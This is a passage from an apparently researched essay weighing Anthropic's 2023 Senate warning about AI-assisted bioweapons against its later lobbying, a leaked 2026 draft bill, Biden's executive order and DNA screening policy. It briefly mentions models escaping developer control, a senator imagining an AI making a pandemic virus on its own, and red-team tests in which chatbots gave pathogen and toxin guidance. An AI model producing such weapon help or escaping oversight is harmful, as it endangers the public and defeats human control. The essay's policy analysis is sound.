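Amodei's 2023 proposal partly addressed the problem of rigid laws. He had suggested that a federal measurement agency oversee the tests, and an agency can update its tests as the science improves. If lawmakers wait for a fast-moving danger to take definite shape, their rules will probably arrive late. Amodei says legislation can take Congress several years, and he compares Congress to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He worries that even the new government actions he welcomes are at least a year behind.

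Amodei may have changed his mind for honest reasons, but the change also suited Anthropic, because transparency laws required much less of the company than the binding tests he had originally wanted.

### The leaked federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

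The draft can be compared with Anthropic's public requests. Anthropic (2026) had set out its Advanced AI Framework in June, the same month as Amodei's essay. The Decoder describes the framework's terms, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft's.

| | Testimony, July 2023 | Public proposals, June 2026 | Confidential draft, October 2026 |
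|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Developers must pass safety tests before release | Government may block a model with unacceptable risks | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Outside evaluators | Independent testers and government experts | Independent evaluators, with a system to rate and assign them | Evaluators certify themselves |
| State laws | Not discussed | Congress overrides them only with rules at least as strict | Congress overrides state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 |

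In 2023 Amodei wanted the developer to show that a model was safe enough to release. Under the draft, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous, and the court would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The word "imminent" could make that especially difficult to show in biology, because a model might help many people make a weapon without anyone knowing who would try or when. If the government had taken Amodei's own 2023 forecast to court, a judge might well have decided that a substantial risk in two to three years was not imminent.

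Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic's June framework had included the system of ratings and assignments to prevent companies from shopping for such audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft required courts to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from failing to block it.

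The bill would also have overridden the state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. American Bazaar (2026) reports that in June the company had told Congress not to block state regulation without a "rigorous" federal law. Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress and requires licensed evaluators, though he credits the draft with better provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's worry about laws that can't adapt.

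Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the June ideas written as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Cimino also said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft need not describe a company's ideal law, but thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic had offered such a weak draft as a starting point.

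In June the Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their release, and Anthropic shut off access to them. This gave Anthropic a reason to distrust the government, so it could sincerely fear AI and still want a judge to check the Commerce Department's decisions. But that distrust doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves or why states should lose their laws.

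Amodei took a much stronger position in November. He wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they complied with AI legislation. He wrote this after the backlash, so the change could be a sincere correction or a retreat under pressure.

### How far the record settles it

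No act in the record proves beyond doubt that Anthropic was sincere. Giving METR access without keeping a veto over its reports comes closest, and the six-week delay comes second. Complaints from investors also suggest sincerity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by The Information, describes Amodei rejecting a proposal to improve the company's image by promoting AI's benefits. One investor called him more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Investors would have less reason to complain if he were using fear simply to increase profits. But Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that included a row of gravestones, so it evidently thought gloomy advertising could work.

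None of this conduct proves that Anthropic was self-interested either, but the leaked draft comes closest. Anthropic did not expect the public to read the draft, so it is better evidence of what the company was willing to accept than an essay written for publication. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is weaker evidence, because a company that feared careless rivals might also have decided not to pause while they continued.

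The filters, the transparency laws and the restricted releases fit both views. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down does too. He wrote that a slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) allows that his concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down.

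The evidence moderately favors the view that Anthropic's leaders believe AI is dangerous, but it also shows that they protect the company when a law might bind it. They asked for a weaker SB 1047 and then drafted a federal bill weaker than one already before Congress. The lighter rules would have benefited Anthropic's rivals too, which counts against the idea that its leaders invented the danger to get strict rules for those companies.

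But most of this conduct concerns AI risk in general, and much of it comes from 2026, when Anthropic was far larger and richer than the company Amodei represented in 2023. The acts closest to his testimony are the promise to pause, made two months later, and the request to weaken SB 1047, made the following summer. The first is evidence that Anthropic acted in line with his warning, and the second is evidence against it.

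## Whether expert backing moved senators, policy and the public

Blumenthal was worried about AI and pandemics before Amodei spoke at the July hearing. In Hendrix's transcript, he opens by saying that people in Connecticut and around the country kept calling AI "scary," and that they were gripped by the image of a machine out of control, perhaps creating "pandemic grade viruses." He told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced these nightmares, which he meant as praise for their "objective fact-based views" of the dangers. The Center for AI Policy transcribed the phrase in the same words.

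He was praising all three witnesses, and the dangers he mentioned included human extinction, so the phrase was not a judgment of Anthropic's biological testing. The written testimony contained no scores to base one on, though he may have known a little more because he and Amodei had also discussed the tests in private.

### How Blumenthal retold the warning

Blumenthal said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that they might come sooner. In the opening statements that followed, only Amodei gave a date for biology, two to three years away. He had also spoken of "a substantial risk," but Blumenthal left that out and attributed the estimate to several witnesses.

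Blumenthal altered the warning more substantially in the second round of questions. He said the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and that they had described it in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. He then imagined an AI that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply.

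Amodei warned about people misusing AI. Blumenthal repeated the pathogen, the date and the suggestion that experts had confirmed the danger, but he left out the human attacker. His version implied that experts had confirmed that a model could or would make a virus by itself. They had never tested that claim, and Gryphon's tests had almost no bearing on it.

Amodei gently corrected Blumenthal. He said the biological risks were likely in two to three years, while risks from truly autonomous models were further away, though perhaps not by much. Bengio was more cautious and said a few years and a couple of decades were both possible. Blumenthal was speaking off the cuff, and he wanted an agency that could deal with both dangers, so the confusion may have made little difference to his proposal. Still, he made the mistake despite having read the testimony and paid more attention than any other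 senator.

The experts clearly impressed Blumenthal in one way. Late in the hearing, he contrasted Anthropic's months of work with "world-class biosecurity experts" with a company that had "basically used graduate students to do the same task." He called the difference enormous, which led him to ask whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Blumenthal thought he had heard about the graduate students from Amodei, who replied that he didn't want to call out any company. If Blumenthal remembered correctly, the comparison that favored Anthropic's testing came from Anthropic's chief executive.

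Graduate students might have been useful for part of the work, since they were closer to the people Amodei was worried about. A good law would have required both kinds of tester and a control group, but no one at the hearing suggested a control group.

The other senators who spoke showed little interest in biology. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and telephone scams, and Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Hawley called Amodei's point about securing the supply chain "absolutely critical" and used it to argue for cutting ties with China.

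### What the newspapers kept

In *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz reported for Reuters that senators of both parties were alarmed about a possible biological attack. This was accurate about Blumenthal, but the story quotes Hawley only on making sure the technology is good for Americans.

Reuters mentioned that Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts. It quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps" but left out his next words, "albeit incompletely and unreliably." It also joined the end of his forecast to the start of his next sentence, omitting the phrase "substantial risk" and the timeframe of two to three years. Reuters also reported that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, so the story as a whole was less alarming than the quotations.

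Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) led with Amodei's warning that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence, and gave biological weapons as an example of misuse. It did not mention the experts. Fox News quoted the forecast in full, along with the remark that the officials Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting."

Some people who read about the hearing never learned of the experts' backing, so it could not have swayed them. Other outlets were also publishing frightening headlines about chatbots and germs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* collects several, including one in which Vox called bioterrorism with ChatGPT "horrifyingly easy."

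### Warnings that came before the hearing

Washington had started to act on AI and biology before the testimony, so what it did afterward cannot all be credited to the testimony. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) covered the danger on June 16, drawing on Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had warned about engineered pandemics for years. It also reported that many leaders in the life sciences thought the subject was a distraction from the ordinary failures of the COVID-19 response.

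On July 18, a week before the hearing, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd announced two bills on AI and public health threats. They pointed to "increasing warnings" that AI might help people develop chemical and biological weapons (Office of Senator Markey, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI*, 2023). One bill, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), would have had the health department assess the risk. Its legislative record lists no action after July 19, when it went to committee. The bill was modest, already written and sponsored by both parties, so supporting it would have been an easy step for senators if the testimony had changed many of their priorities.

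The White House commitments of July 21 already covered biosecurity testing, and The Washington Times reported that Anthropic had warned the United Nations Security Council about the biological threat earlier that month. These events make it less likely that the testimony caused later policy, but the work behind it may still have done so, because Anthropic and Gryphon had been telling officials about that work for months.

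### Two accounts of a box

At the most memorable of these briefings, officials saw a box of test tubes. Bloomberg Law carries the opening of Bloomberg's account, and Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024) quotes more of it. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) almost certainly describes the same event, but some details differ.

| | Bloomberg, August 2024 | The New York Times, April 2026 |
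|---|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2023 | 2023 |
| Chatbot | Claude | ChatGPT |
| Who obtained the materials | Esvelt, at Casagrande's request | Esvelt, by implication |
| Who packed the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who took it to the White House | Casagrande | A colleague of Esvelt's |

Most of the differences between the two accounts are easy to reconcile. The unnamed colleague is presumably Casagrande, and two people who prepared a box together could each be described as having packed it. The accounts of which chatbot they used are harder to reconcile. Claude may have suggested the pathogen during Gryphon's tests, and Esvelt may then have asked ChatGPT how to put it together. But Bloomberg says Claude gave tips on buying the materials, while the Times says ChatGPT outlined which ones to buy. Unless the two men consulted both chatbots about buying the materials, which is possible, one of the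 accounts is wrong.

The difference affects how the demonstration looks. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave Casagrande free rein to brief the government on his findings. If the chatbot was Claude, officials were watching a dramatic presentation of Anthropic's own study. If it was ChatGPT, the alarming product belonged to a competitor, and the man who had questioned it was a university scientist with a long record of such warnings. (Esvelt has since consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

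The chemistry blogger Chemjobber dismissed the demonstration with the box, writing "God it's easy to fool non-scientists" and adding that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. The comparison is unfair, since DNA ordered to match a particular pathogen is much closer to that pathogen than a steak is. But the materials could not infect anyone without skilled laboratory work. People without scientific training might easily forget this when looking at a dozen test tubes, so the demonstration probably persuaded people more than it should have.

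Anthropic's specialist had spoken in person to the White House before the hearing. The White House wrote the most important policy of 2023 on AI and biology, and it did not need to learn about his work from the Senate.

### The senators' framework

On September 8, about six weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint," as quoted in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the framework has five parts: licensing under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

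Biology does not appear in any of these headings. Others had proposed licensing, the part that would have done the most to control dangerous models, before Amodei testified. Altman suggested it in May, and CSET's executive director raised it with a House committee in June. In his opening remarks on July 25, Blumenthal named licensing and independent testing as standards on which the two parties were starting to agree. He had read Amodei's written testimony by then, but he attributed the agreement to the earlier hearings as well.

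The framework would therefore probably have looked much the same if Amodei had not testified. His testimony may have made the issue feel more urgent to Blumenthal, and it gave the senators an example of a catastrophe that a licensing body might prevent. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, archived by AGORA, uses GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would need a license, which suggests that the senators had general-purpose chatbots in mind and not just biology.

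Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023. That December, at Schumer's forum, Casagrande gave senators the fullest public account of Gryphon's tests. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) summed up the discussion in four points, about AI's mix of promise and risk, open-source development, guardrails, and alignment research. He did not mention biological weapons. The statement was short and the discussion broad, but the experts' findings were evidently not what he most wanted participants to remember.

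### Biology in the executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, came closest to what Amodei wanted. It required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023). Until federal guidance on testing was ready, these had to include the results of any tests they had run on "lowering the barrier to entry" for biological weapons. That is very nearly the danger Amodei had described, and the order lists it ahead of hacking and self-replication.

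The requirement was much weaker than the one he had proposed. Under the interim rule, a company had to report any biological tests it had conducted, so a company that had conducted none had nothing to report. This part of the order also did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly. But it required Anthropic and its competitors to share their results with officials, which Anthropic had previously done by choice.

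Other provisions have less to do with his testimony. The order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a thousandth of the computing power that applied to other models. These models are closer to the specialized design tools that Titus wanted senators to distinguish from chatbots. The order also required the Energy Department to develop ways of testing "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. This sounds a little like Amodei's "straightforward extrapolation," but the phrase is too ordinary to show that anyone borrowed it.

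CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes the executive order's biology provisions. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess whether AI increased the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies. Federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. Experts had been recommending DNA screening for nearly two decades, so the idea can't have come from a chatbot study less than a year old. Concern about AI may still have prompted officials to adopt the rule.

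Screening tied to federal funding also does little to stop the people Amodei had in mind. As CSET pointed out, it does not affect a lone attacker without a federal grant. That person could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

None of these provisions refers to the hearing or to Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence against an influence, since executive orders seldom name the people who influenced them. The timing is more informative, because the White House had received the briefing with the test tubes in the spring and obtained the companies' biosecurity commitments in July, and the reporting rule is an obvious next step after those. Gryphon's work may well have shaped the order through these channels, but there is much less reason to think that the testimony did.

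The testimony may have helped make the worry about AI-enabled bioweapons respectable. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that such warnings had come from the heads of AI companies and from Vice President Kamala Harris, who said that these weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity." This shows that people at the top of government had come to share the worry, but not who they got it from.

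### What survived the revocation

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Its DNA provision lasted best. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that Trump's Executive Order 14292 renewed the condition on federal funding, and that his administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcing it instead of trusting institutions to vouch for themselves.

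Trump told officials to produce a revised screening policy by August 2025, but a year after that deadline The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it still had not appeared. The White House biosecurity staff had shrunk from as many as 30 people to a small, changing group that at one point included a junior fellow without a security clearance. The policy came out on November 5, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), it requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The duties fall on the suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on companies that develop AI models.

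The duty to report red-team results, the policy closest to Amodei's warning, lapsed without a comparable successor. The policy that survived best was the one biosecurity specialists had wanted long before chatbots existed. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's oversight as voluntary and short of licensing, with cybersecurity provisions at its center. Hacking was the main reason the government became interested in testing frontier models again.

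Congress has passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI. The Congressional Research Service lists narrower bills from 2025 and 2026. One would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help guard against the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns the next national assessment of biological threats. The Service's summary for members of Congress mentions Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework and September 2026 misuse report, but not the 2023 testimony. The clearest citation of the testimony in a later congressional document seems to be in Inglesby's footnotes.

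That may be a sign of progress, because Congress now has better evidence and more direct sources. In December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity specialist from Johns Hopkins, testified at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and biology without an AI company speaking for her (Pannu, 2025, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*).

Anthropic can't control how politicians use its evidence. Common Dreams reported that after Anthropic released its misuse report, Representative Greg Casar argued that relying on the company to stop its users from making bioweapons showed the urgent need for regulation. Casar was already promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, which goes far beyond what Amodei had asked the Senate for.

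### Experiments on unexpected speakers

Psychologists have studied whether people believe a speaker more when he argues against his own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students arguments about how much power prosecutors should have, telling some that the arguments came from a criminal and others that they came from a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that prosecutors should have less power. When he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

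In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined why this happens. Participants read a speech on an environmental dispute and information about the speaker's background or audience that led them to expect a certain position. A speaker who took the unexpected position seemed less biased and changed more minds. Participants apparently reasoned that if neither his background nor his audience explained his position, the facts probably did.

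This result applies to Amodei only to the extent that his warning surprised people. A senator who expected a chief executive to praise his product should have found Amodei unusually believable. But after Altman's appearance in May, Blumenthal and Hawley already knew that AI executives might call for regulation. Blumenthal, the chairman, had also made his fears plain, so Amodei was not telling him anything unwelcome by confirming them.

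The same research suggests that the warning should become less persuasive with repetition. By 2026 people who followed AI expected Anthropic to talk about danger, so another warning from Amodei would no longer surprise them. A reassuring statement from him might now be more persuasive than an alarming one.

Research on industry funding is relevant because Anthropic had hired the experts. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the trials' quality and what the summaries disclosed about funding. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe drugs from company-funded trials as drugs from trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, and they rated even rigorous trials lower when a company had funded them.

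Senators might have discounted Gryphon's work in the same way if they had thought about who was paying for it. Amodei told them that Anthropic had worked "in collaboration with" experts, and nobody at the hearing asked about money. Still, it is not obvious how much they should have discounted the work. A drug company wants its trial to show that the drug works, but Anthropic's study made its own product look dangerous. The answer depends on whether the warning hurt or helped Anthropic's business, which we can't determine from the experiment with doctors.

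These experiments also tested students and doctors, who read short texts about matters in which they had little at stake. Senators have staff, party loyalties and other sources of information, and they can call a witness back. Nobody seems to have run an experiment closer to this case, though it would be cheap. Researchers could show people Amodei's warning with and without the sentence about world-class experts, and tell some of them that the company had hired those experts.

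### How committees choose their witnesses

It is hard to tell from a hearing whether a witness changed anyone's mind, because the committee chose the witness. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied this choice in *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), using records of more than 74,000 congressional hearings and 755,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witnesses supply more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations can affect whom a committee asks for information.

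The findings about party do not carry over well, because the data end before the AI hearings and the July hearing was unusually bipartisan. The general point about witness selection still applies. Blumenthal wanted to write a law, and all three of his witnesses favored regulation. The panel included no one to argue that practical barriers would defeat most attackers, or that licensing would protect large companies. In closing, he celebrated "bipartisan unanimity" on the need for federal guidance among people he had largely brought together because they were likely to agree.

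Even a chairman who had made up his mind could use Amodei's report of unpublished tests to persuade colleagues, though few of them seem to have used it themselves.

### Companies, scientists and the public

Americans trust scientists much more than they trust AI companies. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts it surveyed. In Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys about scientists, about three quarters of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, though Democrats were considerably more trusting than Republicans.

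Anthropic therefore had good reason to mention the experts, since most people trust scientists more than chief executives. But the two survey questions were worded differently, so their results can be compared only roughly. Pew also asked about companies rather than their leaders, and about scientists in general rather than those hired by a company. The surveys can't show how much people would still trust scientists once they knew which company had hired them.

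There is even less evidence about whether the biological warning changed public opinion. Common Dreams reported a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress in which 68 percent of likely voters supported the ban and pause that Sanders and Casar had proposed. The poll came shortly after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction and others joined in. Its questions were about superintelligence, so a three-year-old study of chatbots and pathogens probably doesn't explain much of that support.

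By then, some of the specialists had started speaking to the public themselves. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The New York Times about testing a chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. The chatbot had described how to make a dangerous germ resist treatment and how to release it, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company, but he said the safeguards it added afterward were insufficient. Senators heard no such criticism in July 2023, when the company that had hired the experts gave the only account of their views.

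The companies were now the ones offering reassurance. Esvelt showed the Times conversations in which several chatbots had given him worrying answers, including one in which Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need in order to act. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had been saying much the same thing to people alarmed by Amodei's testimony.
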